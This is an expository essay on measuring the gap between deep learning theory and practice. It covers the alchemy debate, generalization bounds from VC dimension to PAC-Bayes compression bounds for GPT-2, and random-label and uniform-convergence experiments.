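# Measuring the gap between deep learning theory and deep learning practice over time

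## What the gap is and what could measure it

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Image classifiers, translation programs and the language models behind chatbots all work this way. Engineers have improved these networks mostly by trying things and keeping what worked. Deep learning theory tries to explain why they work, using mathematics and controlled experiments. The gap between theory and practice is the difference between what networks can do and what anyone can prove, predict or explain about them. Researchers disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking and have no accepted way to measure it.

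### Training and generalization

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a paper arguing that such a theory is already emerging, list the ingredients of a training run. There is an architecture, meaning the form of the network; a set of example inputs with the desired outputs; an objective, usually the loss, which scores how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones; and a learning rule. The commonest kind of rule, gradient descent, fits on one line:

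new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the loss at the old weights)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that somebody chooses before training.

A model with a single weight can illustrate the rule. Suppose a gardener wants to predict a seedling's height from its age, using height = w × age, and has measured two plants, one 2 cm tall at one week and the other 3 cm tall at two weeks. If the loss is the average squared error, it is 6.5 at w = 0. Its slope is 5w − 8, so with η = 0.1 the first three steps move w to 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4, and the loss falls to 1.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The weight converges to 1.6, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.1.

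The 0.1 is the training loss, which is of little use to the gardener because the heights of those two plants were already known. The gardener needs the test loss, the average error on fresh examples from the same source. Suppose two more seedlings from the same tray measure 1 cm at one week and 5 cm at three weeks. The model predicts 1.6 cm and 4.8 cm, so the test loss is 0.2. The generalization gap is the test loss minus the training loss, here 0.1. A model generalizes well when it does well on examples it never trained on.

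Adding a second weight gives the model height = w × age + b. With w = 1 and b = 1, the line passes through both training plants and the training loss drops to zero. On the fresh plants, the test loss rises to 1, five times its earlier value. The first seedling happened to be tall for its age, and the extra weight fitted that accident. Statisticians call this overfitting, and for decades it was the standard reason to keep models small.

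Large neural networks do not behave as this example suggests. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, names two surprises. Bigger networks tend to generalize better, although classical theory predicts that they will overfit, and gradient descent succeeds on loss surfaces so irregular that it should get stuck. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight and every gradient at every training step, which is more than most sciences can do with what they study. The behavior is still hard to explain because a great many weights interact, and nobody knows how to describe the data in a few equations.

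### Four things people want from a theory

The seedling model is simple enough to show what a theory might deliver.

One thing people want from a theory is a guarantee, or bound, which is a proved upper limit on test error that holds with a stated probability. Two seedlings are far too few to give a useful bound. People also want quantitative predictions made before the run. For example, at η = 0.1 the distance between w and 1.6 halves at every step, so after ten steps it will have shrunk about a thousandfold. They also want design advice. Here the advice is to keep η below 0.4, because above that each step overshoots the best weight by more than the one before, and to use 0.2 if possible, because then a single step reaches it. Finally, they want an explanation of the mechanism. In this example, w is growth per week, b is height at week zero, and the two-weight line failed because b fitted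 the chance variation in one plant.

For the seedlings, three of the four fall out of the same half page of algebra. For large networks they come apart.

A formula can predict a result without explaining it. The best-known case in deep learning is the scaling law, an empirical formula in which loss falls as a power of model size, data or compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Laboratories use such formulas to plan training runs. But *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can forecast a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it. Preetum Nakkiran, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), gave an older example from physics, Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. The law was slightly wrong and nobody could justify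 it physically until much later, but it captured something real.

A proof can also guarantee a limit on a network's error without predicting the error itself. A bound has to cover the worst case that its assumptions allow, while an engineer has one particular data set, usually an easier one. If a network misclassifies 3% of fresh images and the bound is 60%, the bound is correct but useless as a forecast. A bound of 300% is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. Simon and colleagues explicitly want theory to aim at accurate predictions of the average case, at the expense of rigorous worst-case limits. Nguyen is more favorable to loose bounds, arguing that they help explain why networks often generalize better with more training data, much as the central limit theorem explains why bell curves are so common. That seems right about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't help predict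 the size.

Other proofs show that a large enough network can approximate almost any function one is likely to want. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which sets out what each branch of theory controls and its limits, points out that this result does not specify how training would find the approximating network. It also notes that results in optimization theory, which studies how the training loss falls as the weights change, are often strongest for networks far wider than usual.

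Advice can work without an explanation. Kyunghyun Cho, another of the researchers in Goldblum and colleagues' collection, compared deep learning to medicine, where doctors rely on randomized trials to prescribe most drugs without knowing exactly how they act. Cho added that knowing the mechanism would still help in guessing which other patients a drug might suit. Explanations can also come without numbers, and Nakkiran gave the examples of evolution and the germ theory of disease, neither of which began as a set of equations.

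Much of the disagreement about progress comes from people having different items on this list in mind. In the same interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson insisted that progress had been substantial and that hardly anything people call mysterious about deep learning is still a mystery. Zachary Lipton thought that theory had not caught up even with the deep learning of 2014, certainly not enough to guide practitioners reliably. Both could be right, because Wilson was mostly judging theory by what it explains, while Lipton was judging it by the advice it gives practitioners.

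### The alchemy dispute

People have long complained that machine learning runs on trial and error; Simon and colleagues cite a version of the complaint from 1988. Yarin Gal made an early and unusually constructive statement of it for deep learning in *The Science of Deep Learning* (December 2015). Gal compared the field to people who make fire by rubbing sticks. They can get hotter fires by trying different woods, but they still don't know why rubbing makes fire. Gal proposed using the method of the natural sciences: take a tool that works, form a hypothesis about why it works, derive a prediction, and try to falsify it.

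Gal's own example was dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. Gal and co-workers had explained it in terms of Bayesian probability. Their explanation implied that a certain procedure would reveal how uncertain a network was about its answers, and they tested that. It also implied that dropout in recurrent networks, which process sequences, should switch off the same parts at every time step. At least five earlier attempts to use dropout in these networks had met limited success. Gal posted the draft and invited readers to refute it. In Gal's view, the field lacked falsification, which is more than a negative result. Researchers had recently noticed that batch normalization, a popular trick for stabilizing training, fails in some networks, but they learned nothing from the failure because nobody had a hypothesis about why it worked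 in others.

Two years later the argument became public and heated. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht won a "test of time" award at NIPS, the field's main conference (now NeurIPS), and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced (2017) was covering the dispute by 12 December. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, published the day before, Rahimi and Recht (2017) described a "growing gap" between the field's understanding of its techniques and its practical success. They did not mean "alchemy" as an insult, since alchemists did produce useful things. They wanted the field to replace "trying things until they work" with experiments like those physicists run, which isolate one cause at a time, and were not asking for more theorems.

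Some of their evidence was about how fragile training can be. In one example, changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers sent gradient descent to a drastically different solution. They conceded that another example was weaker evidence, because a colleague had traced it to a rounding bug that turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero. Their more interesting claim was that engineers adjust their networks until the usual training methods can handle them. A faster optimizer may then reach a lower training error but a higher test error, because the network was chosen to suit the slower one. If so, the parts of a deep learning system are hard to study separately.

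Yann LeCun, who was then at Facebook and had helped keep neural networks going through their unpopular years, called Rahimi's charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. His reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, argues mainly from history. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. LeCun argued that theorists gravitate to simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it starts to matter in practice. He compared blaming engineers for running ahead of theory to blaming James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot. He also thought the attitude did harm. The field had dropped neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked, because they had no proofs of convergence, and had favoured methods it could prove things about. LeCun likened this to looking for lost car keys under a street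 light while knowing they were somewhere else.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical approaches matter, that they speed everyone up, and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. Rahimi now described the problem as one of teaching. People like LeCun had run so many experiments that they had an instinct for what would work, but newcomers had no way to acquire it because the field discussed whole models and seldom the small pieces inside them. The Windows on Theory blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) granted LeCun's point about practical goals, but argued that someone who wants to map the terrain rather than find the keys does well to start where it is lit and work outwards.

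The two sides were closer than their tone suggests, since nobody was proposing to halt engineering until there was a theory. They disagreed about whether it is worse to build on methods nobody understands or to throw away good methods for lack of a proof.

### What the steam engine and the airplane show

LeCun's precedents hold up reasonably well as cases where the invention came before the theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine dates from 1712, and Carnot's analysis of an ideal engine came 112 years later, in 1824. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. Lifting-line theory, which predicts from a wing's shape how lift varies along it, came from Frederick Lanchester in 1907 and, independently, from Ludwig Prandtl in 1918–19.

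Carnot's theory set an upper limit on the efficiency of any engine working between two given temperatures. This limit resembles a guarantee, and it doesn't show how to build an engine's parts. Prandtl's theory, by contrast, gave a quantitative prediction that a designer could use.

The aircraft story also partly supports Rahimi. Biderman and colleagues recall that the Wrights got ahead of their rivals by measuring lift and drag in a wind tunnel and tabulating the results, well before a full theory existed. This work falls between theory and blind tinkering, and it is close to the "simple experiments" that Rahimi was asking for.

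VentureBeat quotes a critic named Gilbert, who objects that engineering of this sort historically rested on natural science, whereas deep learning grew out of a metaphor about the brain. This is partly true of aircraft, since Newton had a theory of air resistance in 1726 and Bernoulli related pressure to velocity in 1738, but it is less true of Newcomen's steam engine. A more serious weakness in the argument from precedent is that LeCun's list contains only technologies whose theories were eventually found. Cho's example of drugs shows that a useful practice can go on for a long time without a theory. History makes it unsurprising that deep learning theory is behind practice, but gives no reason to be sure that it will catch up, or when.

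### What a good indicator needs

Biderman and colleagues observe that nobody can score a theory on a benchmark the way one scores a model. They suggest looking for abilities that understanding would give people: predicting a model's properties before its training run ends, intervening when a run is going wrong, and eventually designing training to produce the properties they want. They regard these abilities as necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding, since someone could find a training recipe that works by luck. An indicator here is any quantity that gives partial evidence of how much people understand.

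An indicator is worth tracking only if it can be measured repeatedly over the years. Showing a trend requires measuring the same quantity under the same rules at several dates, even as the networks change, so one impressive theorem provides only a single data point. Repeating the measurement is difficult because the field replaces its standard models so quickly.

The measure also has to be able to show failure. Biderman and colleagues give an example from biology of a prediction that could have failed. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid whose nectar lay nearly 30 cm down and concluded that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Such a moth was found more than four decades later. Explanations in deep learning seldom lead to predictions that could fail in this way. Nguyen notes that several plausible explanations often fit the same behaviour, and that many are devised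 after the fact. A count of published explanations could therefore rise every year without anyone understanding more.

Finally, it should concern systems that people use. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, examined three well-known puzzles. One is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly but starts to generalize only much later. The papers that introduced the puzzles had 7,272 citations by June 2025, but Jeffares and van der Schaar found little sign that the puzzles arise in real applications. They still value the puzzles as stress tests for broader theories. This is the street-light defence again, and it is a fair one, but solving a puzzle that doesn't arise in practice does not by itself narrow the gap.

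No kind of evidence meets all of these conditions, but several meet some of them: the size of the networks that proven guarantees can cover, controlled experiments on why networks generalize, scaling laws, and predictions of how training will proceed. Others are the methods engineers have taken from theory, how much of a trained network researchers can explain by identifying its internal parts, tests of whether anyone can forecast experimental results, and the publication record.

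## How large a network mathematical guarantees cover, and how tightly

A generalization bound adds a margin for overfitting to the measured training error. For decades, mathematicians could prove only margins far above 100% for neural networks. The first useful bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples came in 2017. Since then, bounds have covered much larger networks, but they have become tighter only in some cases, and most apply to an altered copy of the network.

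### Counting the bits in a network

If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, on average one of them gets all ten right, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the eleventh correctly. Training a network is a bit like picking the best guesser, because gradient descent searches a huge number of possible networks for one that does well on the training examples. The more networks there are to choose from, the more we have to allow for the chance that the chosen one did well by luck.

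If it takes K bits to describe the network, in a code that somebody fixed before seeing the data, the crowd contains at most 2^K networks. For any single network chosen in advance, the chance that n independent examples make it look better than it is by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. The chance that at least one network in the crowd gets that lucky is at most 2^K times as large. Setting 2^K × e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the description-length bound, for an error between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

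test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the bound that allows descriptions of different lengths but requires a few extra bits.

With δ = 0.05, the bound holds with 95% probability. A network with one million parameters of 32 bits each has K = 32 million. With 60,000 training examples, its margin is about 13.6, or 1,360%, so the bound is vacuous. A network compressed to 100,000 bits and trained on 1.2 million examples has a margin of about 0.17, so a training error of 10% would guarantee a test error of at most 27%. Nearly all of that margin comes from K, and lowering δ to one in a billion would hardly change it. To bring the first network's margin below 100%, its description would have to use less than a fifth of a bit per parameter.

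The formula also shows that nobody needs such bounds to certify a finished network. If 10,000 test images were not used to train the network, K is zero and the margin is 1.2 percentage points. A much looser bound computed from training data is worth having mainly if it helps explain why the network generalizes.

### VC dimension and PAC-Bayes bounds

Weights can take a continuous range of values, so counting networks isn't always possible. An older approach uses the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. A straight line on a sheet of paper can split three points (not all in a row) into any two groups, but it can't do this for four points, however they are arranged, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3.

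Bounds based on the VC dimension are vacuous unless there are more training examples than the VC dimension, which for a neural network is usually at least as large as the number of parameters. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer are enough to make the bound vacuous. The underlying problem is that the VC dimension describes everything a family of networks could learn. Because these networks can also fit randomly assigned labels, the family's capacity cannot explain why a network trained on the real labels does well on new data.

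PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the network that training actually found. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, one chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over possible weights. The prior doesn't have to be right, because a bad choice only loosens the bound. After training, one replaces the single trained network with a posterior Q, which is usually a cloud of networks centred on the trained weights. In practice this means adding fresh random noise to the weights every time the network classifies an image. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q, and it grows as the posterior moves away from the prior or becomes narrower. With probability at least 1 − δ,

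average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

This bound has the same form as the description-length bound, with KL in place of K ln 2. The two penalties are equal when Q puts all its probability on one network whose prior probability is 2^(−K).

The noise helps because specifying weights more precisely increases the divergence. In the one-weight seedling model, suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the posterior is centred on 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the divergence is about 5.4. Widening the posterior's standard deviation to 0.1 reduces the divergence to 3.1. Each decimal digit of precision adds about 2.3, and a network that works just as well with less precise weights avoids that increase.

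### Bounds for altered networks

Dziugaite and Roy applied this method to networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, trained on 55,000 images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. After ordinary training, they ran gradient descent again to minimize the bound itself, adjusting both the weights and the amount of noise on each weight. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144. The formula above then gives a bound of about 24%, and a version of the inequality that is tighter when the training error is near zero gives 16.1%. The noisy network's test error was about 3.4%, and the original network's was 1.8%. With 2.4 million parameters, the bound was 22.3%. The fivefold increase in size therefore raised the bound by only six percentage points, while the best estimate of the VC dimension rose from 26 million to 187 million.

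In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) bounded the error rate of MobileNet, a compact network for devices with little computing power, on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They deleted two-thirds of the network's weights (pruning), rounded the rest to a few allowed values (quantization) and added noise, which reduced its effective description from 5.93 MiB to 350 KiB. The simple formula would still give an upper limit above 100%, but a sharper inequality gave 96.5%. This is only just informative, since random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. The pruned network misclassified about 40% of the validation images. They estimated that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would have to shrink to about 30 KiB to get a sharp bound.

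Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, found much shorter descriptions. They started from random weights, which a computer can regenerate from very few bits, and let training move the weights only along a limited number of random directions. They then had to store only the rounded distance moved in each direction. The description behind the best MNIST bound shrank from 6.23 KB to 0.38 KB, and the bound for all ten digits fell from Zhou and colleagues' 46% to 11.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the bound was 58.2%. The best earlier bound of this kind was 90%, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, the new bound was 93.5%.

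Using part of the training data to choose the prior gives much lower figures. The same paper gets 40.9% on ImageNet and 16.6% on CIFAR-10 this way, but argues against giving them much weight. If most of the learning happens in choosing the prior, the divergence is close to zero, and computing the bound amounts to testing a nearly finished network on the rest of the data.

Language models brought new difficulties. Neighboring words depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues (2023) treated whole documents as the independent examples. The loss also has no upper limit, because a model can assign a probability close to zero to the actual next token (a word or part of a word). They therefore mixed a small share α of uniform guessing into every prediction, which caps the loss at log₂(V/α) bits for a vocabulary of V tokens. To shorten the model's description, they combined random directions with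 LoRA, a method that restricts the change in each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices.

They trained versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 124 million to 849 million parameters. For a compressed version of the smallest, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for uniform guessing. This is like guaranteeing that the model does at least as well as choosing among 4,500 equally likely tokens, out of about 50,000. The compressed model's actual loss was 10.53 bits, equivalent to about 1,500 choices. An ordinary GPT-2 of the same size reached 4.35 bits, or about 20 choices, but its bound was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than uniform guessing. The bound is thus fairly tight for the compressed model, but that model writes phrases like "but the then the day" and is too poor to be useful.

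*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) improved on this by counting every token as an example. The training text had about 9 billion tokens in about 8 million documents. If GPT-2 small used four bits per weight, the description-length formula would give a margin of about 4.6 when counting documents and about 0.14 when counting tokens. The actual proof needs a different inequality because tokens are not independent. With so many examples, milder compression is enough, and the paper's quantized GPT-2 writes visibly more coherent text. The method also produced bounds for LLaMA2, a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, as Than and Phan (2025) note in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*.

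### Bounds for the network as used

All of these guarantees apply to a compressed, rounded or randomized version of a network. Than and Phan set out to cover the original network. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and compute a margin from the number of training images in each. For 30 published ImageNet networks, with 8 million to 645 million parameters, they report upper bounds on test error between 40% and 56%, while the true test errors are between 12% and 30%. Using held-out images to choose the regions lowers the bounds by ten percentage points.

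These would be by far the best results on ImageNet, but the theorem behind them seems to be wrong. The margin depends only on the counts, so with the basic choice of regions it is the same 36.65 points for every network on the list. It would also be 36.65 points for a network that had memorized ImageNet with randomly assigned labels. Because that network's training error is near zero, the theorem would put its error below 37%, but it would get 99.9% of new images wrong. One step of the proof averages over possible training sets while holding the network fixed, which isn't valid when the network depends on the training set.

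In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound the error of the unaltered network in a different way. They train a second, simpler network, called a surrogate, for which a good bound is available. If the surrogate is wrong on at most 10% of fresh images and the two networks disagree on at most 5%, the original is wrong on at most 15%. Measuring the disagreement takes held-out images, but these don't need labels.

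For a ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million parameters, their best bound on the CIFAR-10 error was 17.4%, while the actual test error was 5.8%. A bound based on the size of the weights was about 4 × 10²¹% for the same network. They also obtained non-vacuous bounds for two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive.

Their tightest image bounds come from a surrogate trained on a random part of the training data and tested on the rest. When they used a compressed surrogate instead, they first trained it on half of the CIFAR-10 training data, and it barely improved afterwards. As with priors chosen from the data, the problem is that the bounds are tight mostly because of the held-out examples. The method is useful when unlabelled images are plentiful and labels are few, but it does little to explain why the original network generalizes.

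| Year | Source | Network | Data | Bound | Actual test error | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Dziugaite and Roy | Fully connected, 0.3–2.4 million parameters | MNIST, two classes | 16–22% | 3–4% (1–2% before alteration) | Randomized version, retrained to improve the bound |
| 2018 | Zhou and colleagues | MobileNet, about 1.5 million | ImageNet | 96.5% | About 40% | Pruned, quantized and randomized version |
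| 2022 | Lotfi and colleagues | Image networks compressed to 46 KB or less | MNIST; CIFAR-10; ImageNet | 11.6%; 58.2%; 93.5% | For comparison, about 6% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Quantized version, trained along a few random directions |
| 2023 | Lotfi and colleagues | GPT-2, 124–849 million | OpenWebText | About 12 bits per token | 10.5 bits at 124 million (4.35 for ordinary GPT-2) | Compressed and quantized version |
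| 2024 | Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million, and LLaMA2 | Text | Non-vacuous | — | Quantized or otherwise compressed version |
| 2025, revised 2026 | Than and Phan | 30 networks, 8–645 million | ImageNet | 40–56%, proof doubtful | 12–30% | Network as used |
| 2026 | Bazinet and colleagues | Small convolutional network; ResNet-18, about 11 million | MNIST; CIFAR-10 | 1.8%; 17.4% | 0.5%; 5.8% | Network as used, with held-out data |

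The size of the largest network in the table grew about 350-fold between 2017 and 2023. Tightness is harder to track because the data and the type of error keep changing. The fairest comparison is between bounds on the same dataset whose priors don't depend on the data. From 2018 to 2022, the best such bound fell by three-quarters on MNIST but only from 96.5% to 93.5% on ImageNet. Network size therefore overstates progress unless it is considered together with how tight the bound is and how much of the original network remains.

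### Whether a tight bound explains generalization

Dziugaite and Roy argued that an explanation of generalization needs a non-vacuous bound, because a vacuous bound holds even for a network that gets every new example wrong. Lotfi and colleagues went further in 2022, claiming that compression alone can explain many of the facts about generalization. Andrew Gordon Wilson, the optimist in Goldblum and colleagues' interviews, was a coauthor.

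They compared two networks of 500,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, one fully connected and one convolutional, which looks for the same local patterns all over the image. Convolutional networks are known to generalize better on photographs, and this one also had a shorter description and a lower error bound. Shuffling the pixels, which destroys local patterns, reversed the ranking. With shuffled labels, neither network could be compressed enough to give a useful bound. They also tested the popular idea that networks generalize because training uses small random batches of data. Training on all the data at every step gave nearly the same bounds, 11.2% against 11.6% on MNIST and 75.3% against 74.7% on CIFAR-10. Any of these comparisons could have gone the other way, so they are better evidence than the tightness of the bounds.

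In *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis found that much of the 2022 bound comes from the training error of the compressed network. That error is large and grows toward the test error as the training set grows, although the original network fits its training data almost perfectly. They argue that the bound mostly measures how well the compression works. The ImageNet figure supports their argument. A 46 KB description gives a margin of about 32 points at most, so more than 60 of the 93.5 points must be errors the compressed network makes on its training images.

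They also object that the divergence hardly changes with the amount of data, or between MNIST and the harder CIFAR-10. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because they seem to have fixed the number of random directions in each comparison, and a fixed number of rounded values takes up about the same space whatever the data. Lotfi and colleagues choose the number of directions separately for each problem, so harder data can lead to a longer description.

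Zhang and Louis prefer a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that randomly chosen weights fit the training set. The bound correctly ranks MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 by difficulty, and it falls with test error as data are added. But they compute it with an approximation that ignores how the network was trained, and they concede that the bound can miss what finite networks learn beyond that approximation.

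The defenders of compression bounds claim less than the title of the 2022 paper suggests. Zhou and colleagues offered their bound as qualitative evidence that compressibility matters, and said it was far from tight. Lotfi and colleagues wrote that they were only scratching the surface. They had shown that compressible networks generalize, but did not claim that networks must be compressible to do so. They also left open how the compressed network's performance relates to the original's, which seems to be the main gap in the argument. The original may well generalize for the same reason as its compressed copy, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

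Their 2022 bounds also favored smaller networks, whereas in practice larger ones tend to generalize better. They suggested that a nonlinear compression method might reverse this, and in 2023 they tried one on language models. The four larger GPT-2 models all had better bounds on bits per token than the smallest, but by at most 0.17 bits, and the bounds did not improve steadily with size. But the smallest model had the best bound on how often the true next token is missing from a model's top 100 guesses. The larger models had received much less tuning, so their bounds could probably be improved.

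## Controlled experiments that test explanations of generalization

A bound can be correct, and even fairly tight, without explaining why a network generalizes. In a controlled experiment, researchers can test an explanation by changing one thing about training, such as the labels, the amount of data or the learning rate, and checking whether the quantity that supposedly explains generalization changes along with the test error. Since 2016, such experiments have ruled out far more explanations than they have confirmed.

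### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label with a random one, which left no relationship between images and labels to learn. They kept the images, networks and hyperparameters the same. The networks memorized the random labels, though Zhang and colleagues had expected training to fail or at least slow down a lot.

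| Network and data | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 52.4% | 100% / 10.5% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.5% / 59.8% | 95.2% / 0.1% |

On ImageNet, the network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels spread over 1,000 classes. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the 0.1% expected from guessing. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The networks could also fit images of pure noise.

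An explanation based only on the class of functions a network can represent can't account for this result. The class is the same whether the labels are true or random, so the predicted generalization gap is the same too. The small Inception network's actual gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels. A bound that holds in both cases must be at least 90 points, which is too loose to explain the 14-point gap.

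This argument rules out VC dimension and Rademacher complexity as explanations of generalization. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a class can match random labels on average, so it is at its maximum if a network can match them perfectly. The argument also rules out uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's result can change when one training example is replaced, whatever the labels are.

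Training in the experiment reached functions that memorize random labels, which also rules out the explanation that training only ever reaches the simple functions among the many a network can represent. A network doesn't need to be especially large to represent these memorizing functions. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. That is about 102,000 weights for their cropped CIFAR-10 images, and the small Inception network had 1.6 million.

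They also tested regularizers, which are techniques for reducing overfitting. On CIFAR-10, removing random cropping and weight decay (which pulls weights toward zero) lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy from 89% to 86%. On ImageNet, removing all the regularizers lowered accuracy by 18 points to 60%, which is still far above chance. The ImageNet network still learned 91% of the random labels when trained with dropout and weight decay. Regularizers therefore help, but they can't be the main reason networks generalize.

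Networks trained on random labels learn more than the labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that this training can help a network later learn real labels, though under some conditions it hurts.

### The reply from PAC-Bayes theory

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which these huge networks are simple. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) replies that such measures had existed for decades. PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds are non-uniform, meaning they give different guarantees for different functions in the same class. A network that can represent very complicated functions can therefore still get a good bound if training finds a simple one.

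The description-length formula shows why the argument does not apply to these bounds. Recording 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. Given the images, a network that reproduces all the labels must, on average, have a description at least that long. Putting K = 166,000 and n = 50,000 into the formula gives a margin of 107%, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. True labels follow patterns, so a much shorter description may be enough. Wilson notes that on MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bounds were informative for real labels and vacuous for random ones.

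The reply is right about the theory, but in 2016 those bounds were still a year from being published. The usual explanation of why networks do well had failed, although classical theory had not been refuted. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that classical theory requires a simple class only for a guarantee that holds whatever the source of the data. A complex class may still do well on a particular source.

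### Bounds that grow with more data

After 2016, many theorists tried to save the older approach by narrowing the class of functions to those that training is likely to reach, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. They still relied on uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error and test error are close for every function in the class at once. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) tested whether the resulting bounds at least shrink as the training set grows.

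They trained five-layer networks on different amounts of MNIST data, updating the weights after each example. To keep the comparison fair, they stopped each run when the network classified 99% of its training images correctly by a fixed margin. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but two prominent bounds grew by a factor of almost five. These bounds divide by the square root of the number of examples, which should make them shrink. But they also include the product of the layers' spectral norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input, and that product grew roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

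The bounds behaved better when the networks trained on the larger batches that are usual in practice, so this experiment's results could be due to its unusual setting. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore constructed a problem in which uniform convergence provably fails.

Each input in their problem has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2u for the class labelled +1 and −2u for the class labelled −1, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m and m is the number of training examples. The noise part consists of D random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, where D is much larger than m. The squares of these numbers add up to 32 on average.

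A linear classifier starts with its weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example. Its signal weights end up at 2mu, and its noise weights end up at the sum of each training example's noise times its label y. For any input, the signal part contributes 2mu · 2yu = 4y to the output, which has the correct sign.

The noise part of a fresh input is nearly orthogonal to the noise weights. If D is 1,000 times m, this noise typically shifts the output by about 1, so the classifier gets about one fresh input in 25,000 wrong. The noise part of a training input, however, is one of the terms in the noise weights, so it adds about 32y to the output, which brings the total to about 36y.

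Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while leaving the signal and the label alone, changes the output to 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets all of these examples wrong. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original.

A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small fraction δ of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If δ is at most a quarter, then for at least half of all datasets, neither the dataset nor its reversed version is excluded. A typical dataset in this group produces a classifier with a test error of at most some small ε and an error of 100% on the reversed dataset. The bound must be at least as large as the difference between these errors, so it is at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the class contains only the classifiers that this training procedure produces, all with low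 test error.

Setting the noise weights to zero would give a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound, similar to the compressed networks that have the best guarantees for deep learning. In this example, though, uniform convergence cannot extend the simplified classifier's guarantee to the original. The same paper shows that standard PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous here, so Wilson's reply does not cover every case.

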